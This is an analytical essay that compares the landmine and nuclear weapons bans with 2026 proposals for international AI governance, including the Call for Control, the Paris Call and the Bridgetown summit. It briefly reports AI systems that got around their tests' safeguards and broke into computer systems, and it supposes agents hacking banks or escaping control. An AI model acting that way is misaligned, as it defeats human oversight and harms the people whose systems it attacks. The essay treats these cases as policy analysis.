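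Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and more than 120 of them signed it that December. It forbids members to use, stockpile, make or transfer antipersonnel mines and requires them to destroy the ones they have. It took effect on 1 March 1999. The United Nations' official record lists 133 signatories, and its dates show that 151 states had joined within nine years of the treaty's adoption.

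The landmine treaty had 162 parties in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 have cleared all their known minefields since 1999. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and contributes to the annual monitoring report these figures come from, but the report also records the treaty's failures at length.

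Another 35 states have never joined or have left, including China, India, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The ban still seems to have influenced some of them. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid more for mine clearance than any other country. The US military may have had little need for mines in those years. But Finnemore and Sikkink pointed out that American officials kept explaining why they needed an exception for Korea, which they would have had no reason to do if they had not recognised a norm.

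That restraint has since weakened. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the policy that had largely limited American use of mines to Korea. Commanders may now decide where to use mines that deactivate after a time, though the treaty prohibits these too.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the first countries to give notice that they were withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty, on 27 June 2025. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each country left six months after giving notice. All five border Russia, which had used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Lithuania said in its notice that regional security had changed fundamentally since it joined (United Nations, *Lithuania: Notification of Withdrawal*, 2025).

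All five countries followed others into the treaty. Lithuania became a party in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland only in 2012. When Lithuania signed in 1999, it said that it would ratify once the relevant conditions were met. Greece and Turkey, old rivals, joined on the same day in September 2003, so neither risked being the only one to disarm, but Russia's neighbours had no such protection.

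Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's mines alone would equal more than a quarter of the number of mines all members have destroyed.

Ukraine, a party since 2005, could not leave because the treaty does not release a state that is at war when its notice of withdrawal expires. This rule may have given the other five a reason to leave while they were at peace. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, and it has made and used mines, including some dropped by drones. At their meeting that December, the remaining members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they only expressed "regret" about the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for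 Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak.

Lebanon, however, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026 in the middle of an armed conflict, after citing its security as an obstacle for more than twenty years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, are not parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, and in Syria many people were hurt as they returned home to land that already contained explosives. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether members obey the treaty.

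### The nuclear weapons ban

Many of the governments and campaigners who had secured a ban on landmines hoped to do the same for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Progress was slow, and the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus, had negotiated no treaty since the 1990s.

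In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons used the findings to argue for a ban. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations in which no state would have a veto. The nuclear-armed states and almost all of their allies stayed away.

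The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records that it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Countries that join the treaty may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let others station them on their territory.

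Most of these states had already given up nuclear weapons under the 1968 treaty, so they had to change little to join. This made the majority easy to assemble, but the rule therefore had less effect than the landmine ban, which required members to destroy weapons they owned.

Countries that cooperate closely with a nuclear-armed state had more to lose by joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017. Swedish newspapers then reported that the US defense secretary had warned the government that signing could damage military cooperation. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign, and it joined NATO in 2024.

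The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) had 75 parties by December 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That is about half as many parties as the landmine ban had at a similar age. Growth has been slow, with only six states joining after the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counted 69 parties in September 2023. The Monitor also classed 139 of 197 states as supportive, based on membership, signatures and votes, which suggests that many governments are more willing to vote for the treaty than to join it.

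The first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, set up a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of money, but it put off creating a trust fund. It also urged the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which boycotted the meeting, to keep their weapons under human control as they bring AI into command systems.

Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign, said the conference was nevertheless affecting the nuclear-armed states. Around the time it met, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France expanded compensation for victims of its own. These are real gains if the conference caused them, but the timing is the only evidence that it did, and neither measure limits any weapon. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 warheads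 remain and that the president of the General Assembly told the conference the number is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says that the treaty can help make nuclear weapons less legitimate, though its defenders do not claim that it will disarm anyone directly. Opponents argue that it divides states and could undermine the 1968 treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Neither effect is easy to measure after five years in force, and Young's slow starters are a reason not to treat the present results as final.

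### Judging the explanations

| | New International Economic Order | Landmine ban | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 120 states voted for the charter | 162 parties | 122 states voted for the treaty; 75 are parties |
| Leverage | Oil, until the early 1980s; UN votes | Evidence and publicity against a weapon of modest value | UN votes; moral pressure |
| What they won | A declaration, a charter, trade preferences and a small fund | A binding ban; more than 55 million mines destroyed | A ban that binds members; a programme for test victims |
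| Who stayed out | The United States and most other large Western economies | 35 states, including China, India, Russia and the United States | All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies |
| What happened later | Debt crisis; members bargained separately | Five withdrawals and new production | Slow growth; arsenals likely to expand |

The issue structure model explains the economic campaign best. Developing countries got attention while oil was scarce, but oil producers could not turn their power over one commodity into power over finance, and the campaign faded as OPEC's market share fell. The international organization model explains why the declaration and charter passed and why the nuclear ban won 122 votes. It does not explain what happened after these texts were adopted, because the votes were held in a body that could not bind those who refused.

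The overall power model explains the rules on nuclear weapons well but those on landmines poorly. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine ban, yet most other states gave up a weapon they had owned, and the United States held back from using mines for years. A defender of the model could plausibly reply that great powers let the norm spread because mines mattered little to them, and that the norm began to fail once a great power threatened its neighbours. Even on that account, weaker states can make rules on issues that great powers care less about.

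The economic process model explains less here, because neither weapons ban was a response to growing trade or new technology. The model does help explain why rich countries rejected the New International Economic Order, because the existing rules still served them well enough that they saw no need for new ones.

The landmine ban fits the norm life cycle most closely. It had committed campaigners and a rapid cascade, and Britain and France were among the critical states that joined. But it is weak evidence, because Finnemore and Sikkink used this case when they developed their account. The nuclear ban is a better test because it came later. More than a third of all states had joined by 2023 and no cascade followed, so a simple count of states does not predict a tipping point. The evidence is more consistent with their suggestion that critical states matter, because no nuclear-armed state has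 joined, and anyone could have named those states in advance.

The five withdrawals from the landmine treaty are harder to explain with Finnemore and Sikkink's theory. They warned that many norms never reach a tipping point, but the landmine norm passed one, and states left the treaty more than twenty years later. The most likely reason is that the late joiners had conformed without coming to take the norm for granted. If so, a cascade of states joining can make a rule look more secure than it is.

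Young's pressures describe all of this accurately. The economic campaign contained a contradiction, because most of its members were paying the higher oil price that gave it leverage. The fall in oil prices shifted power, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an outside force. But almost any decline would seem to fit one of the three pressures, so they are more useful as a checklist than for making predictions.

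Who must comply before anyone benefits explains much of the difference between the landmine and nuclear weapons bans. Mozambique can make its farmers safer by clearing its minefields, whatever the United States does, but it hardly changes the danger of nuclear war by renouncing nuclear weapons it never had. Limits on frontier AI training, like limits on whaling, would be closer to the nuclear case.

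### Four ways in which campaigns lose ground

A coalition may lose its leverage before it secures binding rules. Developing countries had the most influence between 1974 and 1980 and spent much of that time negotiating a fund that opened with a fraction of the money they had asked for. The landmine campaign set a fourteen-month deadline and met it while public attention was high. Most of the mines were gone by the time security in Europe worsened, although the campaign's speed did not protect its gains permanently.

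Opponents can also make separate deals with a coalition's members. The Lomé Convention gave some developing countries terms that others lacked, and creditors dealt with debtors one by one. Each government had good reasons to accept, since a country that cannot pay for imports needs help before a new world order can be negotiated. Washington's reported warning to Sweden also targeted a single country, but with a threat instead of an offer. American trade deals with individual countries undid some of the access-to-medicines campaign's gains.

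A rival coalition may offer a campaign's members or possible recruits something they need more. NATO promises its members protection that rests partly on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear ban offers them nothing comparable. The International Energy Agency, formed by rich countries, reduced the damage that an oil embargo could do, which weakened the developing countries' best threat. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty together. This probably made leaving easier for each country, because none had to go first on its own.

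Finally, new rules may never bind the actors they were meant for. Dupuy would not apply the charter's rule on nationalisation to companies from countries that had rejected it, and the nuclear ban binds 75 states, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring the largest users to ratify before it took effect, but a similar clause in the nuclear ban would have let the nuclear-armed states block it.

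Three cases cannot show how often each of these things happens. All three are famous, and all got as far as a text that a majority of governments supported, so they provide no evidence about campaigns that collapsed earlier. The campaigns to ban landmines and nuclear weapons used similar methods, but they differed in the value of the weapon, the number of states that had it, the alliances involved and the political climate of the decade. Any of these might explain the difference in results.

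These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. The nuclear weapons ban shows that a large majority is not always enough to change what the holders of a technology do, and the landmine ban shows that a treaty can be useful even if the United States, Russia and China don't join.

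## Governments that ask for new AI institutions

In the second half of 2026, governments launched four initiatives for new international rules or institutions on AI. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and Finland and Norway published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. In November, France gathered signatures for a Paris Call, and Barbados and the United Nations held a summit in Bridgetown. The governments behind these initiatives want two different things: a say in who makes the rules for AI, and limits on what frontier developers may do.

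### A say in the rules and limits on developers

A government can get a say in AI governance without getting strict limits on developers, and it can also get the limits without the say. Suppose 150 countries found an AI organization that trains officials, shares data and publishes advice, with one vote for each member. Every member has a say, but a developer in California or Hangzhou may still train anything it could train before. Suppose instead that the two countries with most of the world's computing power agree between themselves to stop all training above a certain size. Developers then face a strict limit that the other 190 or so countries had no part in setting.

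The demand for a say in decisions about AI and the demand for limits on what developers may do are both attempts to change the rules. Developing countries sought a similar say in the IMF in the 1970s, and the campaign against nuclear weapons sought limits on those weapons.

The two demands can support each other. A government that helped to write a limit has more reason to enforce it at home, and a seat in an organization is worth little if the organization decides nothing. But the demands can also conflict. A country without a frontier developer may suspect that limits on training would preserve the lead of the countries that have one, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons that the others had to renounce. It may ask for chips and trained staff before discussing limits. Each government that joins the talks also brings its own subjects, which makes it harder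 to agree on a strict rule about any of them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has demanded a say in AI governance since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. In it, China asked for more representation of developing countries, objected to exclusive groups of states, and supported talks within the UN about an international institution for AI. In July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organization.

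No country publicly joined for a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to establish the organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to the Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report. These are 28 of the 29 signatories, so almost no European or North American countries signed. The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

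Xi presented the organization as a response to the Global South. Under its founding agreement, it is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair and serves all humanity, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Almost any AI body could adopt these aims, even one with no power to restrain developers. Neither Xinhua nor The Straits Times reports any duty on companies.

They also do not report how members will vote, which largely determines the value of a seat. If China keeps enough votes to block major decisions, as it did in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, Laos will have a seat but little influence. If each member has one vote, China has accepted that its partners can outvote it in a body it founded, which would be a much larger change in who decides. In most treaties of this kind, a state that signs has obligations only after it ratifies.

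The organization is not part of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at its launch. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His argument also applies to the new organization, because its 29 members are a small part of the UN's 193 and one of them, a leading AI power, hosts the headquarters.

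China has chosen to found a new institution, but what it rivals is less clear, because no existing institution sets worldwide rules for AI training. It competes mainly for members and attention with US-led groups and the summits that began at Bletchley Park. The draft American letter about "duplicative initiatives" suggests that some officials in Washington also see it as a competitor.

One of its stated purposes could change the regime itself. Xinhua writes that China wants to make AI an international public good. If the members took this literally, the market would no longer decide who gets the most capable AI, which would change what Haggard and Simmons call the allocational mode. But this would require Chinese companies to give up control of their most valuable products, so China is more likely to offer its partners cheap models, equipment and courses for officials, all of which the present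 rules already allow.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Limits on developers are much more central to the statement that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said they acted because people from AI companies had voiced concern about increasingly capable systems. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also mentions AI systems that had recently got around their tests' safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

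The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
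3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first request is odd because the leaders address it to companies yet call the testing mandatory. Although a company can require tests of itself, only a government can require them of the company's competitors. The second request includes common standards that a testing law could use, but no promise to pass one.

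The third request is the most ambitious in any of the four initiatives, although its wording is cautious. To "enable" verification might mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing a method that others can use. To "convene" states means only that they would meet, and they could decide to do nothing. Even so, all states would be entitled to confer about a company's progress in one country. That would be a step towards a new norm, though well short of a duty to ask permission.

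Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the leaders' Call does not propose a treaty to set the rules that inspectors would check. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its inspectors gained the right to inspect most of the world's nuclear activity only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

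The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is also awkward because that agency mostly works to prevent additional countries from getting nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let it inspect some civilian sites, but it cannot inspect their weapons programmes. An AI agency would have to oversee companies in the countries that are furthest ahead, because those companies own the systems that worry Støre and Stubb.

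The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the number had reached 32 by the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa, so the demand for limits does not come only from rich Western countries.

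The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States and China host most frontier developers. Britain has one of the most experienced government testing institutes, and France is home to Mistral, a leading European developer. Their absence did not necessarily mean they were opposed. Seven weeks later, France published its own text, which listed the Call for Control among the efforts it built on.

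Stubb and Støre chose to act through the UN, so they have to work within its limits. Guterres helped by welcoming their initiative on the day it appeared, the same day the UN's scientific panel released a brief on the loss of human control over AI (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). A secretary-general can put a proposal on the agenda, but only the member states can create an institution. A General Assembly majority could set one up but could not make an unwilling country open its data centres.

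### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of governments and companies on 9 November, partly by video. About fifty people took part, including the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the signing of a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

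The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did four civil society bodies, including Yoshua Bengio's research organization, LawZero. Britain and Japan attended but were not among the first signatories, nor were Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

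The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. A government without a testing institute could then compare how several models did on the same test, which is difficult while each developer reports results in its own way.

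The developers also commit to disclosing the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, admitting qualified independent evaluators, building in ways to interrupt a running system, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and plan confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Both sides will improve early warning of serious incidents and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

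These are limits on developers, and in one respect they go further than the Call for Control. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which could cover training as well as release. But "competent national authorities" establish or recognize those standards, so each government would decide what its own developers must do and would gain no say over developers elsewhere. In the United States, where no federal law requires safety tests of frontier models, the promise adds little to what California already requires. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could choose different ways to supervise models.

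The two official English versions of the Paris Call differ in one word. In both, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists "verification", which the Canadian version leaves out. The difference may be only an editing slip, but verification, the means by which one party checks another, was a central part of the institution that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had called for in September.

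The French presidency said that the declaration brought together, for the first time, company commitments to an international response. This claim is generous, because sixteen companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and the Paris text refers to them. In 2023, the G7 countries had also agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process. G7 ministers updated the code's reporting system in May 2026, but Brookings observed that the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The Paris text cited the process as groundwork five months later, which shows that voluntary commitments can drop out of summit texts and return without a vote.

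Signing currently imposes little burden. The presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. Macron has since suggested a penalty, arguing in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that agreement with the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He said in the same message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Gill had counted 17 states and 10 developers shortly before.

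A market-access condition would turn a promise into a rule. It would also change the route from forming a voluntary club to going ahead without the unwilling, because a developer that refused the principles would lose customers. ABC Color's summary of the commitments contains no such condition, so this appears to be Macron's own proposal. France could not easily impose it alone, because France belongs to the EU's single market, where AI models are subject to common European law. The EU would have to adopt it. The principles, such as "strengthen internal oversight", would also have to become precise enough for an official to judge whether a company had met them.

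Britain may take the subject to the G20. Libnanews reports that the British government intends to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the group in 2027. Unlike the first signatories in Paris, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, more than 250 people took part, and the UN had said in advance that the meeting was not meant to produce uniform global rules. The hosts left military AI off the agenda. Gill had expected a senior American diplomat and experts from China to attend, but there is no sign that either government promised anything.

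In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit's hosts ask governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that countries in a region could share a basic level of computing power.

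The second request came from Guterres and is for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. The joint call is for states to begin discussions, but Guterres himself added a deadline, asking them to develop the framework within the next year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which cites the news agency AFP.

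The framework would be a structure within which each country builds its own AI safety institutions. Gill said it would be neither a regulation nor a treaty, unlike the UN's framework convention on climate change, which is a treaty. Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model for all countries. He is mainly trying to address the difference in capacity between countries. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited from the *World Development Report 2026*. If an AI agent disrupted payments in one of the poorest countries, the government might have nobody responsible for finding out why.

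Giving more governments a say can improve safety as well as fairness. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer that tests its model mostly in English may miss these faults, while a university in Pretoria or Bridgetown could find them cheaply. Such tests improve how a model behaves for its users, but they do little about a system that escapes control while still in the developer's data centre.

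At a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale, which is Macron's idea of a market-access condition. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could decline to sell there unless many small states set the same condition together. Cutting off access in Barbados also would not prevent an agent on a server abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank. The liability rule would be more useful against such an attack, if a court in the developer's country would enforce it.

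Money is the other weakness. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' declaration names no donor. In the 1970s, even with oil exporters on their side, developing countries got only a fraction of the commodity fund they asked for. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline he set depends on a successor who has not promised to keep it. He said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI.

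### How the four compare

| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 16 July | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Who leads | China | Finland and Norway | France | Barbados and the UN secretary-general |
| Support | 29 founding states | 20 states and the European Commission at first; 32 states by late November | 6 states and 10 companies at first; 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | The hosts; no list of states that endorse it |
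| Overlap | Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control | Five of its first signatories were also among the first in Paris | France was the only one of its first six states that had not signed the Call for Control at its launch | Ministers from Finland and Norway expected; Macron spoke by video |
| Obligations | Those of membership; no reported duty on developers | None in law | Voluntary commitments by companies and governments | None |
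| Money | No budget reported | None | None reported | About $3 billion sought; no donor named |
| Main demand | A say | Limits, and an institution to oversee them | Limits, under national authorities | A say and practical help, with some limits |
| What would change | Procedures: who decides | Rules on testing; procedures for oversight; perhaps a norm | Rules on testing, reporting and liability | Procedures and national capacity |
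| Route | Founding a new organization | Reform through the UN | A voluntary club; going ahead without the unwilling if Macron's condition is adopted | Reform through the UN |

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch in Shanghai and signed the Nordic call two months later. These positions are compatible because the Shanghai organization gives Kazakhstan a founding seat, while the Nordic call supports limits on a kind of company that Kazakhstan does not have. For a government in his position, joining several initiatives is an easy way to be present wherever rules may emerge. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence of commitment to any one initiative.

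None of the four would end the principle that developers may train what they like unless a law forbids it. The Call for Control comes nearest, because it sets thresholds at which states would meet. The Paris Call sets out more detailed duties, and several companies that would have to carry them out have signed it, but it leaves each government in charge within its own borders. If states combined the two, an international institution could use the Paris Call's common tests to determine when a model had crossed a threshold. Five governments were among the first to sign both texts and are well placed to propose this.

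### Whether declarations lead to binding rules

A signatory could ignore any of the three calls without penalty. At the New Delhi summit in February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement in favour of safe, trustworthy and robust AI. The statement drew broad support because it required so little of them. It contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

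Matthias Spielkamp, who directs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, has a more specific objection to the Call for Control. He argues that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, rather than of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. In a news agency report published by cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing European law and the existing laws against computer attacks. He says reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

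Spielkamp is right that existing law can be enforced sooner than a new treaty can be written. But the laws he names leave gaps that the Call is meant to fill. The EU's duties apply only to models offered in Europe, and laws against hacking usually apply only after someone has broken in. Governments can also enforce old rules while they negotiate new ones. His objection is strongest if ministers use the declaration as a reason to postpone enforcement, and what the European signatories do under the AI Act will show whether that happens.

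Declarations have led to binding rules in other fields. In 1963, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. Just over three years later, governments put most of those principles into the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted in 1948, but the two treaties that made most of its contents binding did not take effect until 1976.

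A declaration can give negotiators an agreed text to start from, so they do not have to reopen every definition. A legislature can copy it into national law, and campaigners can quote it against a government that has signed it. Developers that have publicly accepted a commitment may also prefer a law that holds their competitors to it.

Declarations on AI have so far produced institutions more readily than laws. Britain announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said the next year that other nations had followed its example, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. She was praising her own government, but the other institutes do exist. The UK government announced that ten countries and the EU had agreed at Seoul in 2024 to connect the institutes in a network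 that would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents. The network has since changed its name, and the signatories of the Paris Call want to use it to make their tests comparable. A nonbinding statement thus helped to create staff, methods and working relationships that a later agreement could use, although the network still has no power to stop a model's release.

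California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to a binding result, because it gave legal force to the promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The promise probably made the law easier to pass, since many of the companies already had such documents. But making the practice mandatory still took a legislature with authority over those companies.

The declaration on a New International Economic Order is a counterexample. Rich countries resisted it, and most of it never became law. The declaration on outer space had the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, then the only two countries able to put people into orbit. These are only two cases, and they differed in many other ways, but the contrast fits the history of the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state accepted.

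By that standard, the Paris Call has an advantage over the others because its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that new rules would have to restrain. But a company's signature is less dependable than a state's. A new chief executive can withdraw it, and a company that keeps its promise while its competitors ignore theirs is like the developer in the race game that restrains itself alone. Several of the two companies' largest competitors had not signed when the list first appeared.

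The landmine campaign moved quickly from declaration to treaty because it had a date for signature. Stubb, Støre and Macron have not set a date, and Guterres has set one only for a framework without legal force. Talks without a deadline can last a long time. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and extended those talks to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit.

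## Companies, employees and campaigners that ask for binding limits

In 2026, employees of the leading frontier AI developers, and then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for common rules that would slow their own work. Campaign groups want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nvidia and Meta would rather let each company regulate itself.

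### Why a company might ask to be bound

A developer can refuse to slow down alone and still want a rule that slows everyone. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

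Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The company blames a "collective action problem" in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is about everyone's safety as well as the company's profits, but almost any developer could use it to justify never stopping.

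Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

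Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. It makes no promise to delay when several developers are similarly advanced and one is careless, though a pause might matter most then. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them silently.

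Both remaining promises depend on Anthropic knowing what its competitors are doing, and it admits it often will not. It therefore has a practical reason to want outside inspectors in every company, and its chief executive proposed them seven months later.

### Pacing, pausing and prohibiting

The groups that want limits disagree about what developers should have to stop doing.

| Demand | What it means for developers | When it would end | Main supporters |
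|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | They keep training, but more slowly and with safety checks along the way | No fixed end | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Pausing | They stop training above some level for a time | After a set period, or when safeguards are ready | The Future of Life Institute in 2023; the campaign group PauseAI |
| Prohibiting | They may not build superintelligence at all | Only when stated conditions are met | The Future of Life Institute since 2025; ControlAI |

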